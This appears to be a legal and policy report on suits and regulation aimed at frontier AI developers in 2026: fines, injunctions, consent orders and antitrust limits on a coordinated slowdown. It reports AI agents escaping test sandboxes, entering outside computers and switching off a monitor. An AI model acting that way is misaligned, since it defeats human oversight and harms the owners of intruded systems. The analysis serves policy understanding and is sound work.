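The worst outcomes that worry the plaintiffs may be very improbable in any one year, and the word "likely" in the federal test could exclude them. Suppose that a developer's experiments carry a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing a $1 trillion loss, perhaps because escaped agents disable banks in several countries. The expected cost is the probability multiplied by the loss:

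1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year

A safeguard that costs $50 million a year is worth twice its cost if it removes the risk completely, and breaks even if it removes half. The result also depends on the estimated probability. At 1 in 20,000, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and at 1 in 100,000 it falls to $10 million, which would not justify the safeguard on this calculation.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Judges have reasoned this way about negligence since then. By that formula, a developer is negligent if it refuses to buy a fully effective safeguard that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

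The developer may still have a financial reason to refuse. If everything it owns is worth $200 billion, it cannot lose more than that, however great the damage, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year, well below the price of the safeguard. Insurance may not solve the problem either. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Because the threat of paying damages afterwards is too weak, there is a good argument for letting an authority require the safeguard beforehand.

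But a yearly chance of 0.01%, or about 0.1% over ten years, is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. The FTC faced this problem in the LabMD case, because it had no proof that anyone had misused the patients' data. Its administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015, reasoning that "likely" means probable. The commissioners reversed the decision the next year and said that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even when the chance of it is low.

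The appeals court doubted the FTC's reading when it suspended the agency's order in November 2016, saying that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. Its final ruling in 2018 left the question open. In 2017, a federal judge in California dismissed an unfairness claim over insecure D-Link routers and cameras because the FTC had alleged only that somebody might exploit the flaws. The agency's reading of "likely" has also carried less weight since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

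The FTC's best precedent for a small risk is the International Harvester case, in which the company had sold some 1.3 million tractors and about a dozen people had suffered serious burns. The risk from each tractor was roughly 1 in 100,000, but with so many in use, somebody was almost certain to get hurt. A single AI catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance, by contrast, will most probably never happen, and a court would have no past victims to consider.

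An authority such as the FTC could avoid the problem by basing its case on smaller intrusions, which are "likely" on any reading of the word if agents keep escaping. It could bring in the possible catastrophe only when the judge weighs the injury against the benefits. That would fit the *Wyndham* ruling, which treats both the probability and the size of the harm as relevant. But the intrusions would themselves have to cause substantial injury to consumers, so the agency would still need evidence of that harm.

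California has more room to act, because neither of its claims depends on the words "likely to cause". Judges can stop a nuisance before it does damage, though they have traditionally required proof that the harm is probable. When the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the closure of a hazardous-waste site in 1981, Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that an injunction should require a lower probability of harm when the harm would be severe. His opinion does not bind California courts, but they could use its reasoning to address the trillion-dollar example without finding the loss likely.

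Even a judge who accepted this approach would need a credible estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe, and California's courts exclude speculative expert opinions. The admitted losses of control are too few to provide one. If agents escaped 80 times a year, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean that about one escape in 800,000 ended in catastrophe. Eighty escapes without a catastrophe cannot confirm or refute so small a figure. If the escapes are independent and equally dangerous, they show only that the risk from each one is unlikely to be above about 4%.

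Near misses would be more informative, because an expert could learn from how many of the 80 or more incidents involved administrator access, how long each went unnoticed, and whether any came close to affecting a system that people's lives depend on. California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

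## What fines and binding orders can achieve

If California wins its suit against OpenAI, the penalty will depend mostly on what the judge counts as one violation. In a European or British competition case, the maximum fine would depend on OpenAI's turnover. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. An order that changes how OpenAI runs its tests could matter more than any of these penalties.

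### Fines based on turnover

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year for intentionally or negligently breaking competition law (EUR-Lex, 2009). The same ceiling applies if a company defies interim measures or breaks a commitment that the Commission has made binding. To force a company to comply, the Commission can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. *Part I Competition* of Britain's Competition Act 1998 also sets a 10% limit, and requires the CMA to consider how serious the offence was and how far a fine would deter others.

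The CMA's 10% limit also applies in consumer cases, except that the CMA can fine even a small company up to £300,000.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025, its last full year, was about $13 billion, which gives these maximum sums:

- EU or UK competition fine, or UK consumer fine: 10% × $13 billion = $1.3 billion
- Daily payment for defying the Commission: 5% × ($13 billion ÷ 365) = about $1.8 million a day
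- Coordinated EU consumer fine, at the minimum ceiling of 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, supposing that those countries brought in $3 billion: 4% × $3 billion = $120 million

The European Commission bases the maximum fine on turnover from the year before its decision, so the maximum rises while a fast-growing developer is under investigation. Actual fines are usually much lower. The Commission starts with up to 30% of the yearly sales connected with the offence and multiplies that by the number of years the offence lasted. At a rate of 10%, a two-year offence affecting $500 million of yearly sales would lead to a fine of about $100 million before any adjustments.

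The British consumer fine is the most relevant of these to safety, because the CMA could impose it for a misleading safety claim.

### Penalties counted by violation

American consumer laws mostly set penalties per violation. The federal figure is $53,088, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Arkansas wants $10,000 for a violation, Stan reported, and double that sum if the victim was elderly or had a disability.

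| Law | Maximum for each violation | Violations needed to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, where penalties are available | $53,088 | 18,837 |
| Arkansas consumer law | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| Arkansas consumer law, older or disabled victim | $20,000 | 50,000 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | 400,000 |

California is seeking its penalty from each of two defendants, so 200,000 violations would be enough if both were liable for all of them.

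An advertising case could reach these numbers. Arkansas has about three million residents, and a judge might count each one whom OpenAI misled as a separate violation. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications by Johnson & Johnson about its pelvic mesh implants and fined the company $1,250 for each, a total of $344 million. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what the company's salespeople said in conversation.

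Appeals courts can also overturn large penalties. In 2012 an Arkansas judge ordered the same company to pay $5,000 for each of nearly 240,000 prescriptions of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal, about $1.2 billion in total. The state Supreme Court threw out the judgment two years later, ruling that Arkansas's Medicaid fraud law did not cover the company's conduct.

The same method would produce only a small penalty in a case about containment. If a California judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. The state could ask the judge to count every agent, or every day on which OpenAI ran tests without adequate safeguards, but even several thousand violations would cost OpenAI less than a day's revenue. California's claims about misleading the public could therefore lead to much larger penalties than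 its claims about the tests.

### When the FTC can obtain money

Since an unfair or deceptive advertisement does not normally bring a civil penalty by itself, as the advertising law firm FKKS notes, the FTC needs one of three situations set out in the U.S. Code (2018):

- A company breaks a final FTC order that applies to it.
- A company breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, and knew or should have known that it was doing so.
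- A company knowingly does something that the FTC has already condemned in an order against somebody else, other than a consent order.

Breaking an order can be very expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. But if OpenAI were not already under an order on safety, a first case against it could only result in such an order, not a penalty for violating one.

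The FTC rules that carry penalties cover subjects such as telemarketing, "Made in USA" labels, subscriptions and fake reviews (National Law Review, *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations*, 2026). When a specific law applies, the sums can be large. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty, over how it signed people up for Prime and made it hard to cancel. The FTC could use its children's privacy rule against a chatbot developer. But it has no comparable rule on testing or containment, and writing one could take years.

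Consent orders do not count in the third situation, which is a serious obstacle because the FTC has settled most of its AI cases. The agency does have older, litigated decisions on companies that made product claims without evidence. It could send every frontier developer a notice listing those decisions, then seek penalties from any developer that knowingly does the same thing. A developer might reply that it could not know from old decisions about other products how much evidence a claim about AI safety needs.

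Refunds became harder to obtain in 2021. For decades the FTC had gone directly to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section mentions injunctions, but judges had also used it to order companies to return money. One judge ordered Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business, to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court reversed this, holding that section 13(b) does not allow restitution or the surrender of profits, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). Section 13(b) had been the agency's main way of recovering money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

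The FTC must now win an order in its own administrative proceedings before asking a court for money, as Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. It must also persuade the court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Suppose a developer overstated its safeguards to a million subscribers who each paid $240 a year. Before 2021, the FTC could have sought $240 million in one lawsuit. Now it would need two proceedings, and it might still fail if the developer had been careless but honest.

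The ruling does not affect the states, which sue under their own laws. Companies can also agree to pay refunds in a settlement, though they have less reason to offer much when the FTC would struggle to win the money in court.

### What companies have paid

In March 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million, partly over AI training. Google had promised in 2022 to negotiate fairly with French publishers over payment for their content. The authority found that Google had broken several of its commitments and had used the publishers' content for its Bard chatbot, now called Gemini, without telling them or the authority. The fine was under 0.1% of the 2023 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The authority had already fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying interim measures in the same dispute, but that larger fine did not secure full compliance.

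The best-known fine on OpenAI was imposed under data-protection law rather than consumer or competition law. In December 2024, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined the company €15 million over its use of personal data to train ChatGPT, its failure to report a data leak and its weak age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

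South Korea's data-protection authority had already fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, in July 2023 for not reporting the same leak in time. That is one of the few penalties any frontier developer has paid for poor incident reporting.

In 2025, the Garante fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Anthropic agreed the same year to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, but that was a private copyright settlement. As of early December 2026, no competition or consumer authority appears to have fined OpenAI or Anthropic.

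In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement with US states over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a maximum of $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. A payment of $18 billion would be about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The same share of OpenAI's revenue would be about $1.2 billion.

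Meta will pay the full settlement only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). This gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals, and partly compensates Meta if it alone has to limit its products. Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, though a court still had to approve the deal, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

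A similar clause might appeal to OpenAI. Its spokesperson told Levy that the company wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

### Orders that change conduct

An FTC consent order typically lasts 20 years. In privacy and security cases, it usually requires the company to run a protection programme, keep records, and pay an outside assessor to examine the programme every two years. A similar order for a frontier developer might require it to disconnect test computers from the internet, keep complete logs of what its agents do, and report every escape to the FTC within days. An assessor who came only every two years would miss several generations of models, so the order would need to give the assessor continuous access.

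The penalty for ignoring such an order may be small. Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, so one neglected requirement could cost 365 × $53,088, or about $19 million a year. To seek a larger penalty, the agency would need to find many separate violations, as it could with Facebook because of its hundreds of millions of users. But a federal judge can also order the company to comply, and if it disobeys, it risks being held in contempt.

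The FTC sometimes applies an order to an executive as well as the company. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, the FTC's 2023 order required the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at any sizeable company he later ran that collected personal data. An AI executive who expects to move to another developer might take such a condition more seriously than a fine that shareholders pay.

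Having to delete a model can hurt a developer more than a fine. A 2021 FTC settlement required Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about its face-recognition technology, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with their photos. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, also settled and had to delete algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

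For a frontier developer, deleting a model could mean losing a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The company would argue that this was disproportionate if the illegal data made up a tiny part of the training set, and it might offer to retrain the model or filter its outputs instead. Deletion is also poorly suited to cases about safety, because a developer can build a dangerous model entirely from lawful data. If the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), other people will keep their copies.

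Interim measures are faster, but the European Commission can impose them only if it finds a likely breach of competition law and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Its WhatsApp order against Meta met this test. A danger to the public would not meet it unless competition was also at risk.

An emergency order under data-protection law can change an AI product within weeks. In March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for people who objected to the use of their data for training. The Garante's fine took another 20 months, and a court overturned it.

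Abatement is an order to remove a public nuisance, and the judge can make the defendants pay for the work. In the California lead-paint case, the trial judge ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting and repairing homes. After an appeal narrowed the order to older houses, the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In OpenAI's case, a fund could pay to find and repair computers that its agents had entered. Abatement could also include changes to the tests. The cost would depend on the work needed, not on how many violations the judge counted.

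### Whether a court could halt testing

Arkansas is asking a court to suspend OpenAI's most advanced tests until independent monitors are satisfied with its safeguards, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. The state also wants the court to forbid self-improving models unless OpenAI first shows that they will behave in line with human values. Florida has asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026). Florida's attorney general says OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*.

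A judge could order OpenAI to stop the tests only after finding that the tests themselves were an unlawful trade practice or a public nuisance. If Arkansas proves only that OpenAI's advertising misled people, the obvious remedy is to correct the advertising.

The state would also need to show that the danger is continuing. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court said that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. State courts can apply their own tests, and Florida's courts have often presumed irreparable harm when the government enforces a law that protects the public. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models makes an emergency order seem less urgent, but a judge could still grant one because OpenAI can end the pause at any time.

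Florida argues in its motion that OpenAI has already endorsed the idea, saying the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This is clever but not a very strong legal argument. Altman had said that AI development might have to slow down, which does not amount to accepting that OpenAI's own work is unlawful or that a court should restrict OpenAI alone.

Next, the judge would ask whether a narrower order would be enough. A complete ban on testing could make the public less safe, because OpenAI might keep selling its existing models while learning less about what they can do. An order to isolate the test computers would address the escapes more directly.

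OpenAI has to be able to tell whether it is complying with whatever the judge orders. An outside monitor could check whether a test computer has an internet connection. There is no accepted test for whether a self-improving model will act in line with human values, so that condition would either amount to a permanent ban or leave a judge to invent the standard later. The FTC lost its case against LabMD over the wording of a much less ambitious requirement.

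Location is another difficulty. The Florida Attorney General's June *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to stop unlawful practices "in the State of Florida", but OpenAI could train and test a model without using any computers there. A state court can order a company within its jurisdiction to change what it does elsewhere, but OpenAI would object that Florida was regulating research in California. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so a state judge will have to consider that objection first.

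American courts have stopped risky research before. In 1984 a federal judge, John Sirica, blocked University of California scientists from spraying genetically modified bacteria on potato plants to protect them from frost. The law required the federal agency that approved the experiment to assess its environmental effects, and the agency had not done so properly, so Sirica could block the experiment without deciding that the bacteria were dangerous. An appeals court upheld his order against the experiment, which went ahead in 1987 after further review. Arkansas and Florida cannot point to a similar law that requires an assessment before OpenAI tests a model, so they have to prove much more about the danger.

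A temporary order against a specific kind of badly contained test seems possible if the state can show that OpenAI is still running it. A general halt to advanced testing seems much less likely.

### Whether fines and orders change behaviour

In theory, a penalty deters a company if the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from breaking the law. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $500 million by skipping a safety review and has a one-in-four chance of being caught and punished. The penalty would have to exceed $2 billion, which is more than the $1.3 billion ceiling for OpenAI. Better detection would help as much as a higher fine. If it doubled the chance of punishment, a penalty just over $1 billion would be enough.

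Existing penalties may often be too low to deter violations properly. John Connor and Robert Lande estimated in 2012 that American sanctions against cartels were only 9–21% of the level needed. Such estimates depend heavily on how many undetected cartels the researchers assume exist.

In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from other mills learning that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Frontier AI developers are few and watch one another closely, so a fine on one might also influence the rest. But a developer gains much more from a leading model than a mill saves by polluting a river, so a similar fine might deter it less.

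Publicity can also improve compliance. Matthew Johnson found in 2020 that a press release from the US workplace-safety agency about one employer's violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. OpenAI has had far more bad publicity than any of those employers, but nobody has measured its effect on the company's testing.

Consent orders have a less reassuring record. Google, Facebook and Twitter all accepted FTC privacy orders in 2011 or 2012. Google later paid $22.5 million (2012), Facebook $5 billion (2019) and Twitter $150 million (2022) to settle claims that they had broken those orders. Facebook's share price rose when newspapers reported that its settlement was coming. These cases do not prove that the orders had no effect, because an order makes later violations easier to detect and punish, and nobody knows how the companies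 would have behaved without one.

Facebook's case also shows the weakness of outside assessors. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The lawyer Megan Gray argued in 2018 that assessments under FTC orders relied too much on what company managers told the assessors. An assessor of AI tests would need to read the logs and try to break the sandbox, which takes skills that few accounting firms have.

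In 2016 Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of corporate crime and found that combinations of measures deterred it more reliably than any single one. Some of the firmest evidence is for inspections. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that the state's random safety inspections of California workplaces had reduced injuries by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that were not inspected, with no detectable loss of jobs. Inspectors of frontier models, however, would often be looking for faults that nobody has seen before, rather than known hazards such as a missing guard on a machine.

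## Agreements between rivals to slow down, and what competition does to safety

A fine or court order restrains one developer but not its rivals. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies supported slowing down together, and within a week subscribers sued four of the companies under competition law. The case for a joint slowdown rests on the assumption that competition makes developers less careful, but studies of other industries suggest that whether it does depends largely on who gets hurt.

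### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so American courts condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering their purpose or effects. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are the standard examples. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

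The choice between these methods often decides the case. The legal scholar Michael Carrier found in 2009 that courts had dismissed 97% of rule-of-reason cases over the previous decade because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition. A company accused of a per se violation cannot have the case dismissed on that ground.

Under either method, the plaintiff must prove an agreement, but it need not be written. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough even to start a case if each might have chosen it independently.

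Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a joint slowdown rather well. But Article 101 also has an exemption, for agreements that meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
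- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit.
- The companies still compete over a substantial part of the products concerned.

Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and have to prove it if an authority or a rival challenges them. In principle any agreement can qualify, even one that a US court would condemn per se, but the European Commission rarely accepts that a serious restriction does.

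### Two cases about safety and clean air

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional body that barred its members from competing on price by forbidding them to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that low bidders would cut corners and build dangerous structures. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead).

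The judges reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so they did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. In their view, an industry that considers itself an exception should ask Congress to exempt it. A court that followed this ruling could forbid a pause in AI development even if it believed the pause would prevent attacks.

Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers than to engineers, because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer either, which weakens the distinction.

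The closest European precedent is a diesel-car case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021. From 2009 to 2014, they and Daimler held regular technical meetings about a system that injects AdBlue, a urea solution, into exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue pollutes less but needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, so each knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it reported the cartel.

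This was the first time the Commission had treated an agreement limited to technical development as a cartel. The carmakers could not agree to avoid outdoing one another, but the Commission told them that other parts of their cooperation were lawful, including a standard design for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software.

Unlike the carmakers, who had agreed to do less for the public, AI developers would be agreeing to cut back on work that endangers it. But a joint pause would still limit technical development, so the developers would probably need the exemption. They would have to show that the pause reduces attacks, that subscribers share in the benefit, and that a milder measure, such as a common standard for sandboxes, would not work. They would also have to show that the pause does not eliminate competition between them. This might be the easiest condition to meet,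 because they could still compete over price, service and their existing models.

The Commission accepted a comparable argument in 1999, when it exempted an agreement under which the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe stopped producing and importing the least efficient models. It estimated that the benefit to society from lower pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. Developers who wanted to rely on this precedent would need an estimate of how much danger a pause would remove, and nobody has one that experts generally accept.

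### Sharing findings, setting standards and agreeing on pace

"Safety cooperation" can take several forms, with very different legal risks. Sharing safety findings is the least risky. If one developer tells the others how its agents switched off a monitor, they can all fix the same fault and still compete. The legal risk comes from also discussing subjects such as release dates, training plans or prices.

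Developers already do some of this without an exemption. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities and threats. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results.

Fear of antitrust law may still prevent deeper cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that it could deter joint testing and the pooling of resources even where they are plainly beneficial. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that this harm is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies narrow, delay or never begin. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of US developers not working together to stop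 distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training on its answers. It proposes limited antitrust relief so that they can.

A common standard goes further, because it governs how each company behaves. Developers might agree, for example, to run cyber tests only on computers with no physical connection to the internet. Courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason, but companies can use them against competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court let a plastic-conduit maker's antitrust claim stand. An AI standard that only the richest developers could afford would raise the same suspicion. It would be easier to defend if outsiders helped write it and any company was free to exceed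 it.

An agreement to slow down carries the most risk, because it limits what companies bring to market. Felstead discusses a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger and the model meets agreed thresholds.

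The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is low. A formal contract between them to pause could be illegal per se. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

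### The dispute of autumn 2026

In July, before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for help with a joint slowdown, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called on the developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

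Amodei published his essay on 12 September. The second of its three steps caused the legal trouble because it asks companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

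The other chief executives responded the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, according to the subscribers' complaint as summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed to be paced and committed OpenAI to the first step, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed in July.

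Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. Stan reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The same day, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Godoy described Ferguson's remarks as the first public sign of how the Trump administration viewed the idea.

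On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. Their only claim is under section 1, and they seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the plan might be illegal. Stan noted that the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns.

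The subscribers say they overpaid because an AI subscription includes ongoing improvements, and slower improvement at the same price gives them less for their money. If a court decided that a slowdown had made each subscription worth $1 a month less to 10 million people, the loss would be $120 million a year, and the companies would owe three times that, or $360 million. But Levine reported that the subscribers concede in their complaint that the slowdown had not yet affected any product.

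Proving an agreement may be harder still. "I agree with Dario" could mean only that Altman shared an opinion, and none of the public replies set a speed limit or a date. The plaintiffs also point to regular meetings between the companies since July. Those meetings help the defence if they covered only vulnerabilities and tests, but the plaintiffs' case becomes much stronger if people discussed release schedules. Only internal records could settle this, and the plaintiffs will get them only if the judge lets the case go ahead.

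A senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The EU chief's view, as given in that title, is nearly the opposite of Amodei's. Law360 reported that by October, when the US administration dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, whereas Amodei's essay had asked only for a narrow waiver.

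The next proposals put more weight on binding limits. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. If a law set the limits, the companies would not have to agree on them.

OpenAI returned to the idea of an agreement between companies on 30 November, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied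 on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

Rivals who choose a common measure are doing something that resembles setting a standard, but if they promise not to build anything that scores above a certain level on it, they are limiting output, which is legally much closer to what the carmakers did.

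By early December no exemption had become law, and neither US agency is known to have approved an agreement on the pace of development. No ruling is known in *Buist*, where the companies' answers were due in mid-October and the first case conference is on 23 December. Experts still disagree about the law. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

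### Lawful ways to slow down

A developer can always slow down alone without anyone's permission, as OpenAI did when it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Section 1 does not apply because there is no agreement. But Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a better way to decide what to do next.

Announcing a conditional pause is legally riskier than just pausing. If a chief executive says "we will stop if our rivals stop", the FTC could treat the statement as an invitation to collude, which can break section 5 of the FTC Act even if nobody accepts. In 2006 the agency settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had told the company's only rival, during a call with investors, how to end a price war.

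Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a slowdown. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not stop railway companies from campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers in *Buist* do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Joint lobbying could lead to a rule that binds every developer, including those that did not ask for it. But *Noerr* protects only the request, so the companies can be liable if they begin to slow down together while Congress considers it.

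Companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. In July 2020 it told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that they could exchange information about factory capacity for Covid-19 antibody treatments, provided they did not discuss prices. A request about AI safety would give officials the details they say they lack. The letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. The department also publishes the letters, which is good for public trust but awkward when the plan concerns a security hole that has not been fixed.

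General guidance would help more companies at once. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked the public what should replace them. In March 2026, Lawfare published a proposal that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks the agencies to begin by restoring a safe harbour they once gave the healthcare industry for exchanging information.

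That safe harbour would be a poor fit for frontier AI. It required at least five participants, none supplying more than a quarter of any statistic, and data more than three months old. There are few frontier developers, and a warning about escaping agents is of little use after three months. ITIF regards the old rule as only a baseline and wants the agencies to build on it.

Government could instead lead the work on standards. Officials would convene the developers, hear from smaller companies and independent researchers, and then decide the content themselves. This reduces the risk that incumbents write rules to suit themselves, though incumbents would still have most of the expertise among the participants. It also requires a government that is willing to lead.

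Official encouragement is not a defence if companies then make their own agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity. So neither the state legislators' letter of 4 September nor the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House on 29 September would protect a private agreement between developers on the pace of development.

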